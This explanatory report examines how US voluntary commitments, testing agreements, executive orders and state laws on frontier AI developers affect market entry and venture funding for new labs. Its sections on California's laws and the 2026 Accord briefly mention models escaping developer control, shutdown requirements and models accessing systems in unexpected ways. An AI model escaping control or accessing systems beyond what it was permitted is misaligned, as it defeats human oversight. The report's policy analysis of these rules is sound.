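# Government Policy on Who May Build Frontier AI: Voluntary Commitments, Licensing and Venture Funding

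## Permission, disclosure and promises: the distinctions that matter

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States, build them. Since 2023 governments, especially the US government, have tried to influence how these companies work. They have asked for public promises, ordered reports, debated licences, tested models before release and restricted the sale of the chips needed for training.

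Whether any of these measures limited who can build frontier AI is a separate question from whether any discouraged investors from funding new developers. A rule that bars nobody can still worry investors, who have to guess what the law will be when the firm is five years old. The number of new firms can also stay the same under a strict rule if nobody was going to fund them anyway. Some investors say officials told them outright not to fund AI start-ups.

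### Frontier models, compute and new labs

Many rules identify frontier models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, and more compute has generally meant a more capable model. The most common threshold in American rules is 10²⁶ operations.

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, in a large training run. At that rate, one chip would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 30,000 chips would take a little over three months. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

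That is a great deal of money for a young company and not much for the leaders. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks who uses the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. On the same assumptions, that fleet would get through 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours. (OpenAI could not really point all of it at one job, since roughly half of its computing in 2025 went to serving customers.)

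In its statistics, Epoch AI counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. This definition is easy to apply, but compute no longer tracks capability as closely as it did. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report of the disclosure, adds his remark that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. It is therefore safer to define the frontier by what models can do, and to treat compute as a rough proxy that is becoming less reliable.

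Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold the capacity to build frontier models. A challenger would usually start with venture funding, in which investment firms buy shares in young private companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn back the cost of the whole portfolio. But most AI start-ups that raise venture funding never train a large model. A rule about training barely affects a company that sells a legal-research tool running on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and that company's success is not evidence that a newcomer could reach the frontier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that such firms often stay dependent on infrastructure that a few incumbents supply. Here, a "new AI lab" means a recently founded company that trains its own general-purpose models.

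### Four tests for any measure

Four questions are enough to place almost any measure:

1. May the firm go ahead without anyone's consent?
2. Does the rule apply when the firm trains a model, or when it releases one?
3. Which firms fall above the coverage threshold, the level of compute, revenue or spending at which the rule starts to apply?
4. What happens to a firm that refuses?

A driving licence is a form of permission that must come before the act, and anyone who drives on a public road without one breaks the law. The requirement has almost no threshold, since occasional drivers need a licence as much as daily commuters do. But it covers driving a car on the road, not building one, so a hobbyist can build a car in a garage without a licence. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a permit to release a model. A permit to train a model would be more like a permit to build a car, and it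 would stop a newcomer much earlier, before the firm had anything to sell or to show investors.

A tax return works differently. A shopkeeper opens the shop, trades for a year and then tells the government how much it took in. In many countries, people below a certain income do not have to file at all. Someone who refuses to file may pay a fine or, in serious cases, go to prison, but the offence is the failure to report, and the trading itself was lawful. The tax office cannot forbid a business because of what an honest return shows. Reporting duties still cost money, and the accountant's bill is a greater burden for a small firm than for a large one.

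A signed pledge binds only those who choose to sign it, and only at the stages of work its text mentions. A restaurant owner who declines to join a campaign against food waste can keep cooking. An owner who signs and then forgets about it can too, but would face some embarrassment and perhaps liability under the ordinary law on misleading customers.

The trouble with pledges is that firms may not be free to refuse them. A government can hurt a company in other ways because it buys software, approves exports and opens investigations. If firms that decline a "voluntary" request lose contracts or face a sudden export order, they in effect need the government's consent even though no statute says so. This is usually called de facto licensing. To tell whether it exists, one has to look beyond the text of an agreement to what happened to firms that refused, or to whether any firm felt able to refuse.

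Who a rule covers can matter as much as whether it requires permission. A licence that applied only to the two richest companies in the world would keep out no newcomers, at least until they grew, while a reporting duty on every start-up that rents a computing cluster might discourage quite a few. Much of the argument over AI rules is therefore about where to set the numerical thresholds for coverage.

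Governments have set compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule issued in January 2025 and dropped by the Trump administration that May, used 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). American state bills often combine a high compute threshold with a second condition, based on either the cost of that compute or the developer's revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate individual smaller models if they pose a systemic risk.

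Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations greatly changes which firms are covered. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, identifies 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations. They came from twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, China's Huawei, the French start-up Mistral and the American start-up Inflection. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶. Epoch marks the Opus estimate as speculative, and McCandlish's later disclosure gives reason to suspect that it is too high. Several other models on the list have no estimate, so the true number above 10²⁶ may be higher.

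The effect of a fixed threshold also changes over time. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, so a rule written for a dozen companies could cover many more. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because a developer can reach the same capability with less compute and stay below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators keep updating the figure and use other measures alongside it.

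Both problems arose in late 2026. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California's frontier AI law, but from June 2026 it proposed 10²⁵ for large developers, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the lower figure could burden smaller developers and so help the better-funded labs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) supports the objection with the comparison that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. That comparison looks weak given Anthropic's disclosure, since some frontier models evidently use far less. The worry about smaller firms is harder to dismiss, because Mistral and Inflection, both venture-funded, were already on the list at 10²⁵. A revenue condition like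 those in the state bills would address most of that worry, since young labs usually have little revenue.

### Why few firms would reach the frontier anyway

Few firms develop frontier AI, but the barrier keeping others out need not be the government. In September 2023, before the United States had any binding federal rule aimed at frontier developers, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models already tended towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can.

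Their main reason is the gap between fixed and running costs. Suppose training costs $100 million, about the low end of the estimates for GPT-4, and each conversation costs five cents to serve. (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "single-digit cents" when ChatGPT came out.) To break even, a firm with 100 million conversations has to earn $1.05 from each one, while a firm with ten billion needs six cents. The smaller firm can have equally good engineers and still lose, even without regulation. One model also serves many industries with minor changes, so a firm can recover its training costs from law firms, hospitals and programmers at once.

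Vipra and Korinek did not think that money alone kept new companies out of the market in 2023. Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI, but they judged that costs this high would not deter entrants for long at the performance level models had then reached. They thought the serious barrier would come with larger models. They expected lively competition behind the frontier, because older chips are easier to get and more engineers know how to build those models.

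Costs have since risen roughly in line with that argument. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. It puts training programmes for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars each, and gives projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027.

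The final training run is now a small part of the bill, though. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counted $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments in the company's stock-market filing. These sums pay for experiments and serving customers as well as training, but a new lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to fund all three.

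Chips are scarce even for those who can pay. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI capacity in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that this would still not meet demand. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But the same analysis reported that the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a newcomer can still rent some chips. It has to bid for them against Anthropic, which agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's data-centre capacity.

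Hiring skilled staff is a similar problem. Few people have trained a model at the largest scale, and most of them already work for the leading firms, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to join a firm that is behind. Vipra and Korinek noted that it takes years to train more. By 2025 even Meta, which had plenty of money, was struggling to catch up. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, delivered soup to some researchers in person and offered enormous pay packages.

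Epoch AI's survey of chip users covers five top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI grew out of xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023, so at least one newcomer joined the group while governments were writing their rules. But it had one of the world's largest private fortunes behind it, which makes it a poor guide to what an ordinary venture-funded lab could do.

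Not everyone accepts that the barriers will last. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes large models as becoming a commodity. Its best evidence is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, and o1 was already on the market when R1 appeared. Matching a known result is cheaper than achieving it first, which fits the competition behind the frontier that Vipra and Korinek described. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues more carefully that if ever-larger training runs stop bringing worthwhile gains, the leaders' advantage in resources weakens, researchers leave to found their own labs, and investors spread their money over many of them. The paper also allows that another scarce input, such as chips for running models, could restore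 the incumbents' lead.

Anthropic's disclosure bears on this dispute because, if a frontier model takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations, its final training run may cost no more than a well-funded start-up can raise. But McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and finding those takes compute too. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A new lab can copy a published method cheaply, but to find the next one it needs good researchers and enough spare chips to test many ideas that fail.

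## Voluntary commitments from the leading companies, 2023 to 2026

The US government first tried to influence frontier developers through voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven companies had made such commitments on AI safety. *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

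### The promises of 2023

Four of the eight commitments dealt most directly with how a firm builds and releases a model. The companies would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. They would share information about risks with governments, researchers and one another. They would also develop watermarks or similar markings so that people can tell when AI has produced a picture or a recording. The other four commitments covered public reports on what each system can and cannot do, channels for outsiders to report flaws, research into social harms, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

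Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen.

Most of the sixteen signatories were large or long-established, but four were new AI labs that trained their own general-purpose models. In a news report on the first round, O'Brien and Miller described Anthropic (founded in 2021) and Inflection (2022) as start-ups. The September round added Cohere and Stability AI, both founded in 2019. Scale AI was also a start-up, but it mainly prepared training data for other firms. An invitation to sign alongside Google and Microsoft was probably good publicity for a company as young as Inflection.

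The September text covered different models from the July one, and the change mattered more to small firms than to large ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July promises applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which meant GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. A model weaker than GPT-4 was therefore exempt. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so a small lab that improved its only model was covered, however far behind the leaders it was. In effect the White House had removed the coverage threshold, although a firm could still avoid the commitments by not signing.

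O'Brien and Miller noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House presented the commitments as a stopgap. The law firm Jones Day's summary, *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), quotes the intention that they should last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

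### How far the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, made the most thorough attempt to find out whether the companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator. They counted only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

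The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent (25 of 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed only months before the cut-off, scored 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. The first group's two extra months are unlikely to explain a gap that large, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the promises better.

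Among the new labs, Anthropic was the exception. Cohere scored 43 per cent, and Inflection and Stability AI 37 each.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Only Anthropic published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. The average for schemes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws was 34 per cent. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated content, but half of the companies passed by default because they made no audio or image models. The other eight still averaged 84 per cent. Every company published something about what its models could do, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway.

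These numbers measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Except under the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. A company with excellent security around its model weights has decent reasons to keep the details private, and would score zero if it did. Scores can also be too high, because a public document describing a policy earned the point whether or not anyone followed it. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

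The scoring was also less exact than the decimals in the paper suggest. The two researchers agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores before discussion, which the paper calls substantial agreement. But on yes-or-no questions where about half the answers are yes, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The scoring was inexact mostly because of how the promises were worded, since it is hard to say what would count as failing to "advance privacy". I would not read much into a gap of three or four points between two companies, but the gap between 80 and 37 is surely real.

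The study cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no record of what the companies would have done without them. An earlier, simpler check suggests a modest effect at best. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the answers as showing progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report problems.

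The low scores are almost reassuring for a new lab, because three of the four new labs had no public evidence for more than half of the indicators and the commitments contained no penalty for that.

### Testing agreements with the government

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department. Wang and colleagues explain that these memoranda of understanding let the institute use the companies' models directly to assess their risks. The agreements covered major new models before and after release. They went well beyond the 2023 promise because government staff could run their own tests instead of reading a company's account of its results. Staff could report their findings to the company, but the agreements gave them no veto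 over a release.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", but continued its testing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before their release.

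Five developers had agreed to testing in the two rounds. A lab outside that group could release a model without testing, so the agreements did not keep anyone out of the market. They may have given the participants an advantage, because a company that has worked with the testers for two years knows what they look for. That advantage became more plausible in August 2026, when the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting models before release. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, only a select group of companies would know the details. Taking part was still optional, but a new lab could not use the framework to prepare for the tests.

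### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an executive order of the same day that replaced the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI had become part of SpaceX.

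The Accord fits on one page and contains four voluntary steps. Each company is to set up "robust internal controls" and hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work. A board committee is to evaluate the findings of internal and external auditors, so the company also needs an internal audit team. Public companies check their accounts in a similar way. The 2023 commitments listed measures such as testing and watermarking, whereas the Accord is mostly about who checks the work inside and outside the company.

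Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what it contains. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, one of the critics they interviewed, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

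The companies had a large part in writing the Accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the signing, and Huang gathered support for it. People who worry about regulatory capture would expect regulated firms to draft their own rules. But for this to be capture, the rules would also need some way to hurt rivals, and the Accord set no penalties and placed no demands on anyone who was not party to it.

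It had no timetable either, until the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The plan is to include controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

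Four weeks is enough time for a company to sign a contract with an auditor, but little more. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and that the pledges remain voluntary. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant with very weak standards.

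Membership of these arrangements has changed over time. The table shows the main developers and suppliers, and its testing column covers only the agreements of 2024 and May 2026.

| Company | 2023 commitments | Testing agreement | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 2024 | Signed |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 2024 | Signed |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2026 | Signed |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2026 | Did not sign |
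| Meta | July 2023 | None | Signed |
| Amazon | July 2023 | None | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | None | Signed |
| xAI (now in SpaceX) | Did not sign | May 2026 | Signed |

### What a promise means for firms that never signed

xAI is the best test of whether the 2023 commitments kept anyone out. Musk founded it in the year the White House collected its signatures, and it never joined them. It still raised money, bought chips and trained Grok-3, one of the largest models of its time. It did sign a separate international pledge at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but nothing about the White House commitments stood in its way. Musk's wealth does not spoil the test, because a promise that a firm has not made costs a poor firm no more than a rich one.

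Signing exposed companies to a direct legal risk that companies that had promised nothing did not face. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a broken public promise as an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC now also has a role in the Accord, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that its chairman would help lead the task force that oversees AI policy.

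A promise can still indirectly affect companies that didn't sign it, most obviously if a legislature turns it into law, and this has partly happened. The executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, whether or not they had signed anything, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The promises, which were meant as an interim step before regulation, continued after the order ended. California later required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the EU's AI Act requires testing and cybersecurity for the models it classes as posing systemic risk. These laws overlap with the promises but don't copy them exactly, and their thresholds exclude most small firms.

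The Accord has not become law, although its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps". If Congress did so without a threshold, a new lab could find it much harder to comply than Google, which already has auditors and independent directors. A start-up's board may consist of two founders and an investor, none of whom could sit on an independent committee.

The government could also use its contracts to reach firms that made no promise. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had tested it to the agreed standard or hired an auditor. That would bind every firm that wanted federal customers, perhaps including start-ups that sell through a larger contractor, but firms that did not comply could still sell to other customers. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Accord made signing a condition of selling to the government. A July 2025 executive order used this method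 for other ends, telling agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and political neutrality.

Informal pressure through contracts would be harder to see. Microsoft and Amazon both sell a great deal of cloud computing to the federal government. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the other executives agreed to the Accord, yet neither company signed. Their reasons are not clear, but they evidently did not think they had to sign to keep doing business with the government. A young lab with one federal contract might feel less free to decline.

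The courts could also apply a promise to firms that never made it. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable. The classic American example is the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. The court held the owners responsible even though few tugs carried such radios, reasoning that a whole industry can fail to take reasonable care. Someone harmed by an untested model could similarly argue that the developer should have done what the leading companies had publicly agreed to do.

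No American court has yet used the White House commitments to judge an AI developer's conduct in a well-known case. A plaintiff would have a stronger case on testing before release, which the leading developers practise and describe publicly, than on the security of model weights. The defendant could point out that eleven of the sixteen companies that promised to secure their weights had published no evidence of doing so.

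## Duties to report and disclose: the 2023 executive order and the laws that followed

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the first binding federal rule aimed at frontier developers, on 30 October 2023, three months after the voluntary commitments. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and covers subjects ranging from work visas to veterans' health care. The duties on developers of large models take up about two of those pages.

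An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it has to rest on powers that Congress has granted. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Congress had passed no law on licensing AI models, so the order could not easily go much further than requiring companies to report.

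### What the 2023 order required

The order told the Commerce Department to collect information from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company had to describe its training plans and how it protected training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to disclose who owned and held the model weights and how it guarded them. It had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what it had done about any problems they found.

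Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³.

Training a model at the biological threshold would cost about $140,000, a thousandth of the roughly $140 million needed for 10²⁶ operations, and a university department could afford that. This threshold was therefore the one part of the order that could plausibly reach a small organisation. It probably applied to EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded in 2023 by former Meta researchers, which in June 2024 announced a protein model trained with about 10²⁴ operations. The company also announced $142 million in early funding, so the reporting duty evidently did not deter its investors.

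Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data centre, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips. Such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A lab that used a third as many chips and trained the same model over three months would have to report the model but not the cluster.

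Commerce was to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyber attacks. The interim threshold was again 10²⁶ operations. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would have to check their customers' identities and keep records of their names, payment details and internet addresses. Biden's message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, describes these as record-keeping and reporting requirements. A French lab renting chips from Amazon would have lost some privacy but would not have needed anyone's approval. Commerce proposed the regulations in January 2024 and had not finished them when Biden left office.

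Several passages in the order were also meant to help small firms. One policy goal was an open market "so that small developers and entrepreneurs can continue to drive innovation". The order directed agencies to watch for dominant firms using their control of chips, computing power or data against competitors, and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers for the same purpose. The practical help was modest. For example, the Small Business Administration was to prioritise AI when awarding up to $2 million in prizes to programmes that train start-ups, which is a little over one per cent of the cost of a training run at the reporting threshold.

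The order did not require companies to obtain a licence. A company could start a training run the same day it told Commerce about it, because the order set no waiting period and gave officials no power to refuse. Officials also could not stop a release, whatever the test results. The order did not require companies to run tests. Until the government published guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any relevant tests it had chosen to conduct.

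The order's duty to report began before training, which made it stricter in that respect than most of the laws that came later. A start-up that had raised money to build a very large model could fall under it before renting any chips. The Commerce Department also had to update the thresholds regularly, and could have lowered them. Prominent venture investors attacked the order, and uncertainty about future thresholds is a more reasonable ground for complaint than anything a company had to do in 2023.

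### How many developers the order reached

The order lasted less than fifteen months, and no publicly known general-purpose model crossed 10²⁶ operations in that time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first to do so. xAI released it in February 2025, about four weeks after the order ended.

At least one company probably had something to report, though. The duty covered plans and training in progress, and xAI must have done much of its work on Grok-3 while the order was still in force. Its data centre in Memphis, which opened in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia chips, was also close to the threshold for clusters. So the first developer known to have crossed the main threshold was a lab less than two years old at the time, and the order did not prevent it from building the model.

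Commerce began collecting information on 26 January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. In September it proposed a permanent system. Under the draft rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email Commerce every quarter about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it was conducting or planned for the next six months. Commerce would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and 14 days to correct any incomplete answers. A company that stopped training large models would have to keep confirming this for seven more quarters.

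The draft narrowed the order's reporting duty by no longer counting a vague intention to build a large model some day. It also widened the duty by dropping the condition that a cluster must sit in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading its chips over several connected buildings. Biological models would get a separate survey.

Commerce estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and noted that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the paperwork to take these companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among fifteen, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. Even at $300 an hour, this would cost around $100,000 a year for a company spending at least $140 million on one training run. The penalties were more serious,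 and the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* warned that companies risked civil and even criminal liability if they failed to comply.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had adopted the draft rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that he did so through Executive Order 14148. After that, no federal rule required frontier developers to report their training runs, although the voluntary testing agreements continued. The 10²⁶ threshold survived in state law.

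### California's rejected bill

California had tried to go much further than the order. State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable disasters. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

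The bill would have let the developer judge whether the risk was unreasonable, so it did not create a licence. But the state's attorney general could have sued a developer who judged wrongly. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a $140 million training run, the first fine could have been up to $14 million.

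The shutdown requirement, which critics called a kill switch, was among the most controversial parts of the bill. CSIS notes that it went well beyond anything the EU had considered when negotiating its AI Act. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and required companies that rent out computing power to identify their largest customers. Much of the industry opposed the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a group of experts to advise on a replacement. In their June 2025 report, they emphasised transparency.

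### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and counts the computation used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run. Most of its duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which is a developer above that threshold with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

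*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers incidents in which a model helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The developer must review the framework every year and publish the reasons for any important change within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

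A smaller frontier developer has far fewer duties. When it releases a model, it must publish a short transparency report with seven items, including the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The model cards that most labs already publish can meet this requirement if they include all seven items. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for warning the authorities.

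The law imposes fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only on large developers. A small developer that published no transparency report would break the law but face no fine under it. Under the whistleblower rules, however, an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size. The legislature said it was "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but added that such companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might then be necessary.

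The listed violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. The state's attorney general can enforce these commitments even though the company writes them itself, so a cautious company may promise less.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, shows that the act's thresholds and most of its duties closely follow California's. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Large developers must also keep a statement of their ownership and business details on file with the state. According to CSIS, an early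 version required outside audits, but that requirement was dropped after fierce opposition.

Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It was the third state law of this kind and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its payment must not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

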